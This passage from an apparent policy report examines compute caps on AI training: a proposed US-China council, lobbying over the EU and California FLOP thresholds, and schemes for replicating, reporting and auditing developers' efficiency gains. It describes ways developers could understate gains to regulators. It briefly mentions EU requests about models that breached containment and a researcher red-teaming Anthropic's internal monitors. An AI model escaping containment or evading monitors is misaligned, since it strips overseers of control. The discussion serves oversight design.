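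Countries that block stricter limits often have both commercial interests and objections of principle. The Chinese fleet took 37% of the krill catch in 2025. Russia's fisheries institute told Fishnews (*Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*) that linking krill rules to a protected area has no legal or scientific basis, but it also complained that the plan would push boats out of the most productive waters.

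### A council of two governments

The Montreal Protocol's remedy would not help the American-Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose, because a majority of two members requires both. The draft allows the council to grow, but under a consensus rule each new member could also veto a cut. If every member had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a cut, at least one would object 19% of the time in a council of two, 65% in a council of ten and 94% in one as large as CCAMLR. Governments do not decide independently, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

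The draft's emergency cuts resemble the krill rule that lapsed, because they expire after thirty days and either government can refuse to extend them.

The draft reverses the default for individual training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which cannot start if either country's inspectors refuse them. If one government vetoed a cut that the other considered overdue, the other could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above the level it wanted. After three years of 3x annual gains, that would mean refusing runs above 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The vetoing government would therefore gain less from blocking the cut than the 27-fold figure suggests. But its inspectors could retaliate by refusing the other side's runs, and the agreement might not last long if both sides were refusing runs.

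Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have endorsed any cap. President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" (see section 1) seems to rule out a technical body with power over American training runs. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. China is generally more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for governance through the United Nations, but also asserted every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. China could invoke that principle against a cap that it thought favoured American developers. The planned dialogue on superintelligence would let the two governments exchange views, but it sets no limit that either could veto tightening.

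The treaty records are a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave under a cap, mainly because so few states train frontier models. Scher and colleagues describe the two countries as the centres of most frontier development, and estimate that if both stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments can bargain directly, and each would know who had blocked a cut. Each may also fear what the other could do with a more capable model, and asbestos exporters and fishing nations have no such reason to agree. But if either government refused to lower the cap, other countries could not restrain its developers by agreeing among themselves, whereas they could adopt their own export controls when Russia held up new ones.

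## Who has influenced the setting of AI rules and thresholds so far

Treaty records rarely show company influence, but it is easier to trace in the making of current AI rules. The developers that a compute cap would bind have already lobbied over those rules, and in Europe some of that lobbying concerned a FLOP threshold. It is easy to read too much into this evidence. A company that meets an official has access. It has influence if the meeting changes the official's decision, and it has captured the decision only if the change serves the company at the public's expense. Changed decisions are much harder to document than meetings and donations, which leave plenty of records.

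### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They did not invite employees of general-purpose AI developers. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

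| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or lend them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
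| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor coverage or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of a standards body | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that they had while the rules are still under debate. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the kind of capture that commentators on AI mention most.

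A researcher at a European think tank described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have better numbers than their opponents. This bears directly on threshold reviews, because estimating efficiency gains is almost entirely technical.

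The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much effect it had. Showing people a list also prompts their answers, and the sample was neither random nor large. No one suggested that companies were seeking capture through the structure of regulatory bodies, such as who sits on a panel, but few such bodies existed in early 2024.

### What companies put in writing

American agencies invite public comments when they propose a rule or ask for information before writing one, and they publish most of them, which leaves a written record of attempts to influence the rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to study whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, one way that information capture might work. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the files that agencies keep on each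 proposal or request. They dropped very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. In the statistical model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources and a university comment nearly ten. The difference was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses.

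Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of the self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

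That conclusion is sound, but citations are a poor measure of what a developer knows. A developer that tells an agency how much compute an unpublished method saves has no paper to cite. Interviewees named information management, usually the withholding of information, in nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, and overload in only one. Companies that keep their best evidence to themselves would be expected to submit comments with few sources, but so would companies that put less work into their comments.

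The study has no data on private meetings, dinners or phone calls, and it leaves out supplementary documents that commenters attached. It also can't show what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule. Earlier research on American rule-making, which Tran and colleagues review, is divided. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, of 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Firms may leave arguments that cite sources to their trade associations, which cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as the firms did.

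In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane et al. (2026) make a far stronger claim. They identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company that breaks a copyright law has not shaped the law's content, so part of this count falls outside regulatory capture as defined in section 1. The rest are attempts at capture and opportunities for it. The count is good evidence that companies work hard to shape AI policy, but it does not measure how many rules they have captured.

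### How the EU arrived at 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity then took legislators by surprise. By late 2023 the Parliament, the Commission and the member states were negotiating over whether to also regulate the developers of the underlying models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls this one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics of the talks.

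In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He had criticized the technology industry while in office, but after helping to found Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

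American companies lobbied too. Documents obtained by Time magazine show that OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. By mid-2023, its chief executive was publicly calling for AI regulation. Industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered in 2023, according to a campaign group's count that Wei and colleagues cite. That figure leaves out unregistered contacts and does not show what anyone asked for.

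Negotiators reached a deal in December, and *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that it would cover the model behind ChatGPT. The deal set binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The EU based its compute threshold on existing models and did not calculate how much compute makes a model dangerous. The Commission explained that the threshold covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. On 9 December, the law professor Hacker (2023) listed the same models and perhaps one or two others, and concluded that the threshold was too high.

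France, Germany and Italy lost on the main question, which was whether the duties would be binding. They did better on the threshold, which appears to have spared every European developer at the time. Calling this capture would require evidence that negotiators would have chosen a lower number without the lobbying, and the public record does not appear to contain any. One innocent explanation is that negotiators may have wanted to start with a handful of models because the office that would enforce the rules did not yet exist.

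The argument for protecting a European champion looked weaker after February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had argued for European independence while negotiating with a large American company. Mistral may still have wanted a looser rule for the reasons it gave.

### Why the number has not changed

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can act without a new law, but either the Parliament or the member states can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. If nobody acts, the threshold stays at 10^25.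 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

The two criteria in the Act pull in opposite directions. Frontier training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, according to an expert report summarised by Agenda Digitale (2026), an Italian trade publication. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models has to rise at that rate. But if it is meant to catch every model as capable as the leading ones of 2023, it has to fall as algorithms improve. Three years after the deal, the choice of purpose matters enormously:

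| Purpose of the threshold | Change per year | Level in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch only the leading models | Rises 4x to 5x | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Stay as written | None | 10^25 |
| Catch any model as capable as those of 2023 | Falls 3x | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| The same, with faster efficiency gains | Falls 10x | 10^22 |

A company can use one sentence of the Act to argue for a higher threshold, saying correctly that the old one no longer reflects the state of the art, and a campaigner can use the same sentence to argue for a lower one by citing algorithmic improvements. Only the last two rows would matter for a compute cap meant to hold capability constant, and a treaty could avoid part of this dispute by stating that purpose in its text.

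The review has moved slowly. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states the following month on plans for an update. That October, the Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study that does not necessarily represent the Commission's views. Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

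Capture by the largest developers does not obviously explain the delay. Their new models would remain above the threshold even if it rose to 10^26, as one proposal cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends, so an increase would mainly exempt smaller competitors. Companies just above the threshold have the most to gain from a change, and they have not obtained one. The Commission may simply be weighing an up-to-date threshold against predictable rules, a conflict that Bertuzzi also identifies.

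A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If officials often accepted such arguments, the rule would loosen without any change to the threshold. Developers also supply the compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the compute rules it compares all rely on self-reported training FLOP.

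### The panel and the forum in Brussels

The scientific panel that advises on the AI Act would be the natural place to discuss a new threshold. Its 60 members started in June 2026, and none may work for an AI provider (see section 4). According to The Brussels Times, the panel's subjects include model classification, systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The panel spent most of its first months on more urgent matters. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It then contributed questions to formal requests for information that the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

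The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and social risks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The Commission's account does not mention the compute threshold. Members could still take it up, since they may propose their own topics, but the AI Office strongly influences what they work on first.

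Industry has a place in other bodies. A separate Advisory Forum on the AI Act includes companies alongside academics and civil society. The Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which the Commission convened in April 2026 to advise on European competitiveness, has a much larger industry presence. By Agenda Digitale's account, it brought together:

- nine European AI developers, among them Mistral and Black Forest Labs;
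- about 50 technical researchers;
- about 40 experts from other companies and investors;
- about 20 people from think tanks and universities.

If each developer counts as one participant, companies and investors made up about two-fifths of the total. Large non-European developers took part as well.

In its July report, the forum asks for more computing power, more capital, and an exemption in data-protection law for training models. The AI Office published the report and promised to work on implementing the recommendations. Less than three weeks later, on 2 August, the office gained the power to supervise and fine developers of general-purpose models. The panel's independence therefore protects only one route by which advice reaches the regulator. A developer whose employee cannot sit on the panel can still help write the office's list of priorities for industry.

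This is evidence of access, and perhaps of agenda-setting. The report has no legal force, and parts of it run against developers' interests. It warns that companies use their most capable models internally before release, so public authorities don't fully know what those models can do. Any forum on competitiveness will also include companies that compete in the market. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the forum began to advise on which models the AI Act should cover.

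### Who revisits California's threshold

The United States had a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for about fifteen months. President Biden introduced it by executive order in October 2023 and left the Commerce Department to update it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had revised the threshold.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 after several large developers and investors opposed it. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Algorithmic progress gives this objection technical merit, but the objection also happened to suit companies that wanted no such law. At Newsom's request, a group of academics then prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,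 Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommends that the state have ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace FLOP with another measure.

The law that followed, SB 53, again uses 10^26 FLOP. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets a definition, which counts against a measure that only the developer can calculate.

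Under SB 53, the legislature decides whether to change the threshold. The department can only recommend a change, and the threshold stays at 10^26 unless a new law passes. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation from 2027. Companies that dislike a recommendation can lobby the department, then the legislature, and then the governor. They can also seek help from the Trump administration, which opposes state AI laws and set up a task force to challenge them in court through an executive order in December 2025.

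Two other Californian bills deal with private oversight. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state. A developer that supports such bills is accepting outside scrutiny rather than trying to escape all oversight, but it may also be choosing a regulator that needs its business. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which argues for licensed private regulators, acknowledges that they might help their customers cheat on the government's goals, but adds that several competing regulators would give the government more sources of data. To assess a developer's support for either model, it helps to know who would choose and pay the auditor.

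### Election money and staff moves

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

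The industry is divided on whether to regulate, and by these figures the side that wants lighter rules had at least five times as much money. This spending shows how much companies care about the outcome, but a donation to a candidate who already agreed with the donor does not change how that candidate votes. It can still affect who wins, and legislators who see a colleague targeted may avoid positions that could make them targets too. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials had read Andreessen Horowitz's earlier promise to fund elections as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

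Staff have moved in both directions:

- Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.
- Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at the White House under Biden, also went to Anthropic.
- Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI.
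- Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to developers.

Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which a move from government to industry coincided with better access for the company. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

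None of these moves is known to have altered a threshold. The patent and SEC studies in section 4 suggest that the effect would depend on what the employer wanted from the official, and nobody has run a comparable study of AI officials. Governments also need these people's expertise. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, points out that borrowing staff from companies builds expertise but raises revolving-door concerns. Shareholdings are a more direct conflict of interest. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which summarises work by Birhane and her co-authors, says there are many examples of public officials who own equity in companies they regulate.

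### When developers ask for rules

Developers do not always resist regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked the American government for a way to pace AI development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

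A company's support for a rule is compatible with capture if the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own (see section 2). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that campaigners who want such a rule for moral reasons help make it respectable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legislators who rush to protect the public may invite capture by relying on the dominant companies for expertise.

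SB 53 fits this theory poorly. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so if anyone gains an advantage, it is smaller competitors. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested a motive that fits better. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would have to change little and their peers would have to keep up. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and several had already done so voluntarily. Anthropic could therefore support the bill without changing much, which makes its support weak evidence of either public spirit or capture. Another expert thought that some companies sincerely want public safety to be a priority, and the ease of supporting SB 53 doesn't rule that out.

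Amodei's proposals would place a heavier burden on his own company. He committed Anthropic to accept outside evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops and access close to that of its own risk staff, and would be free to publish their findings. A company that wanted to control what regulators know would be unlikely to volunteer for this. Constantin (2026) is more critical in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointing out that EU law has required much of what he describes since August 2025, including adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents, and that his post never mentions Europe.

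A slower pace could also suit the leading companies. If every developer slows down equally, the leaders keep their positions and spend less to defend them. But followers can copy methods that are already known, so a leader's lead may shrink if it slows down. Which effect is larger probably differs between developers, as it does for a cut in a compute cap (see section 2).

Amodei also asks the government to mediate safety talks between competitors or to give such talks a narrow exemption from antitrust law. There is a good case for this, since no developer wants to slow down alone. But the German carmakers in section 5 colluded at technical meetings, and an exemption for safety talks could give developers under a compute cap a lawful setting in which to agree on what to tell a review panel.

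Developers have so far backed measures on transparency, testing and the speed of development. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean stopping. None of these measures would forbid a training run above a fixed size, so developers' support for them is weak evidence of how the same companies would behave if a panel proposed lowering a cap below the size of their next model.

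## Independent replication and mandatory reporting of efficiency gains

The transparency rules that developers have supported so far do not require them to report how much less compute their methods need each year. Mandatory efficiency reporting would require this, and in independent replication, a team with no stake in the result would repeat the measurement to check it. A reported gain is of little use to a panel if nobody else can reproduce it, so what developers must report depends on what a replication team would need.

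### Measuring a gain by experiment

Most of the estimates in section 1 compare models that companies had already released. A replication team would train its own models, in four steps:

1. Write down an old method and a new one in full, including the data and all settings.
2. Train models of several sizes with each method, recording the FLOP used and the performance reached.
3. Fit a curve of performance against FLOP for each method.
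4. Pick a level of performance and compare the FLOP that the two methods need to reach it.

The efficiency gain is then

gain = FLOP needed by the old method ÷ FLOP needed by the new method

The table gives invented results for an old method and two possible replacements. It shows the share of test questions each model gets wrong. The last row extends the fitted curves beyond the experiments.

| Training FLOP | Old method | Method A | Method B |
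|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 10^21 | 32.0% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| 10^22 | 25.6% | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| 10^24 (extrapolated) | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

The old method's error rate falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in FLOP, and its fitted curve reaches 36% at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Method A reaches 36% with 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 3x. Its error rate also falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase, so the gain is the same at every size.

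Method B looks identical to method A at 10^20 FLOP, but its error rate falls by 22% with each tenfold increase in compute. It would need only 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match the old method's performance at 10^24 FLOP, a gain of 6.8x. A team that tested method B only at the smallest size would report a gain of 3x, and the resulting cap would be 2.3 times too high. Even at 10^22 FLOP, the two new methods differ by only about one percentage point, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

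### Why small experiments mislead

The Transformer is a real example of a method like B, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run (see section 1). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of 2023, and estimate that switching from an LSTM to even an early Transformer gives a 352x gain at that scale. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, so a small error in the slope of either curve would change it a lot.

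Most of the other improvements tested gave about the same gain at every size, and less than 10x in total. Small-scale replication should therefore work for routine improvements. It could fail badly for a rare new design, which is the kind of discovery that would weaken a compute cap most.

Small experiments can also overstate a gain. Researchers have announced several optimisers (the rules by which training adjusts a model's numbers) that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest model size tested. Many of the original claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting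 a single setting made AdamW twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues conclude that a fair test tunes both methods equally hard, covers a range of model sizes and amounts of data, and compares models only after training has finished, because their ranking can change during training. The inventors of new optimisers had reason to want large gains, but a developer under a cap would want small ones and could get them by tuning the old method more carefully than the new one.

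Honest teams can also reach different results. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar retest at the same time and ranked the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the amount of text each team's models processed per training step, which depended partly on the hardware. A panel should probably commission at least two replications before relying on a figure.

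The choice of which old method to compare against matters as much as how well it is tuned. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against a simpler Transformer. For a cap, the natural baseline is the best method known on the date from which effective compute is counted. The team should also test all the changes together. Multiplying the separately measured gains of the steps from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gives 21.7x, but the steps combined gave 7.9x.

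### Testing at the size of the cap

A review can avoid most of the extrapolation if somebody trains a reference model when the cap first takes effect, using the full 10^24 FLOP and the best methods then available. At each later review, the team looks for the smallest training run that matches the reference model's performance using current methods. That run's FLOP becomes the new cap. If methods have become 10x more efficient, the run needs 10^23 FLOP, so the experiment stays below the current cap.

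Cost is a weak objection to this test. At the prices and chip speeds in section 6, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $55,000 to $165,000. Tuning would require many more runs, but most could be far smaller. Wen and colleagues ran their study on chips equivalent to about 12 H100s.

Deciding what counts as equal performance is harder. Researchers often compare models by how well they predict text, but this doesn't work when the models were trained on different data. It also misses much of what post-training adds. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Benchmarks capture these improvements, but developers can tune their models to do well or badly on them.

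Under the MIRI draft, the team would also need special permission, because it would be testing techniques not yet on the approved list.

### What a developer would have to report

A replication team can only test methods it knows about. One possible reporting duty looks like this:

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company, university or state laboratory that trains a model above 10^22 FLOP, including its subsidiaries and contractors |
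| Training FLOP | The total for every run above 10^20 FLOP, including failed runs, with the chip records behind it |
| Methods | Every change since the last report that cut the FLOP needed by 10% or more |
| Performance curves | All fitted curves, including the forecasts that the developer used to plan its own runs |
| Internal models | Test results for the best unreleased models |
| When | Every three months, and within two weeks of finding a gain of 2x or more |
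| To whom | A small technical unit of the review body, which passes only the measured gain to governments |
| Penalty | A fine, loss of permission for large runs, and personal liability for the executive who signs |

The reporting threshold for runs has to be well below 10^22 FLOP, because developers usually try a new method on small models first. The MIRI draft leaves such runs free of oversight. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which is enough compute for a developer to learn a good deal about a new method without reporting it.

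Requiring developers to hand over their internal forecasts along with their reported gains makes it hard for them to plan runs around a gain of 10x and report 3x. The requirement copies the comparison that exposed the German banks' risk estimates. The three-month interval limits how far the panel falls behind, since methods that improve 10x a year become about 1.8 times as efficient in three months.

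Inspectors could check part of a report against other records. Cloud companies already log chip-hours and hardware for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these logs as usable today. The logs do not cover developers that own their data centres. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track the FLOP it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a hostile owner could probably interfere with them. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. None of these records shows whether a developer used its best method in the run.

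### Which current rules cover efficiency

No rule in force appears to require developers to report their efficiency gains. The closest requirements cover the risks of models that developers use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) compares the requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose texts are largely the same, with those in the EU.

Researchers have proposed more detailed disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions about what internal models can do, how developers use them, and who supervises them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects the pace of progress.

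| Rule or proposal | What developers report | Efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Models above 10^25 FLOP; how developers use a model, including to build other models | Not covered |
| SB 53 (California) | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Not covered |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Largely the same as SB 53 | Not covered |
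| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Large training runs and computing clusters | Not covered |
| Charnock and colleagues | Benchmark scores, share of computing used by internal models, degree of human oversight | Not covered directly |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research and its effect on progress | Indirect evidence |
| MIRI draft treaty | Code, data and FLOP for declared runs; access to restricted research | Calculable, but no duty to state them |

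If a developer reports the training FLOP and test scores of its models every year, outsiders such as a review panel can estimate how its efficiency is changing. The estimate would still be based only on released models and depend on what the developer counted as training.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from voluntary disclosure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains previously unpublished data on how AI is speeding up the company's own work. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses internal metrics to track how fast its models improve. If other developers do the same, a reporting duty would mostly require them to hand over figures they already have.

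### How many runs to check and how large a fine to set

Suppose developers declare 50 runs and understate the efficiency of three. Inspectors pick ten runs at random. The chance that all three understated runs are among the 40 they leave alone is

40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 = 50%

The inspectors therefore have about a 50% chance of checking at least one. If they pick 20 runs, the chance rises to about 79%.

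Inspectors can check a run and still miss the understatement, especially if the developer merely tuned the run carelessly. If inspectors recognise an understated run 70% of the time, their chance of catching at least one such run falls to 37% with 10 checks and 63% with 20.

These chances determine the fine. Let B be what the developer gains from a looser cap, F the fine and p the chance of detection. If the developer keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it, cheating does not pay when

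p × F > B, so F > B ÷ p

If inspectors finish before the panel sets the cap, a developer they catch also loses the benefit. It then gains B only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

p × F > (1 − p) × B, so F > B × (1 − p) ÷ p

The table applies both formulas to a looser cap worth $100 million to the developer.

| Checks | Chance of detection | Fine needed if the check comes after the decision | Fine needed if it comes before |
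|---|---|---|---|
| 10, always accurate | 50% | $202 million | $102 million |
| 10, 70% accurate | 37% | $272 million | $172 million |
| 20, always accurate | 79% | $126 million | $26 million |
| 20, 70% accurate | 63% | $158 million | $58 million |

Checking before the decision reduces the required fine by $100 million in every row. Slow enforcement raises it, and a seven-year delay nearly doubles it at section 5's interest rate. Inspectors can also improve on a random sample by always checking the runs that most influence the panel's estimate.

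The audit samples only declared runs, so it cannot catch a developer that keeps its best method out of all of them. No fine, however large, would deter that developer unless it risked being caught some other way.

A government that helped its developer understate an efficiency gain would also be unlikely to fine it. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council respond to a country's violations by demanding more monitoring, requiring the country to give up AI chips or calling for sanctions. But the Council first has to find a violation, and the United States and China would both be judging cases against themselves.

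### Trade secrets and dangerous methods

Efficient training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a competitor that learned one could start using it immediately. Charnock and colleagues respond to a milder version of this objection to disclosure by suggesting that developers publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. That may be enough for a description of safety measures, but an efficiency check requires more because somebody has to be able to rerun the work.

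A secure review site could allow inspectors to measure an efficiency gain without learning the method behind it. The developer would install its code on the review body's chips, and inspectors would choose the model sizes and the tests. They would leave with only the FLOP counts and the test scores, which are all the panel needs to calculate the gain. The MIRI draft already allows inspectors to rerun declared workloads, though the purpose there is to confirm that developers described them accurately.

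However, developers could use sealed code to cheat. The code might start from a model the developer had already trained, which would make the method look more efficient than it is, or contain settings chosen to make it look inefficient. At least a few inspectors would therefore need to read the code. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff are bound by confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. Companies can also grant deep access when they want to. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

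The objection is stronger between governments. The MIRI draft requires the Technical Body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also requires it to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A laboratory or company in either country that reported a fivefold gain would therefore be giving its method to the other country's government, which is a strong reason to conceal it. Exempting training methods would solve this, but the draft gives both governments unfiltered access because neither is likely to trust the body's conclusions without checking them itself. A compromise might let each government's experts watch a test at the secure site without taking the code away.

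The review body could also spread dangerous methods by accident. An archive of the world's most efficient techniques would be an obvious target for spies, and a technique that cuts the FLOP needed for a dangerous model to a tenth also makes that model easier to train in secret. The body could reduce this risk by deleting the code after each test and keeping only the results, but later disputes would then be harder to settle. Strict secrecy has a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company.

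Lowering the cap would still reveal some information. If it falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, every laboratory learns that a tenfold efficiency gain exists, and knowing this makes the gain easier to find. The body has to disclose the cap to those who must obey it, but it can avoid announcing which developer made the discovery, and it can combine several discoveries in one cut so that outsiders cannot tell where to look.

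### Retesting released products

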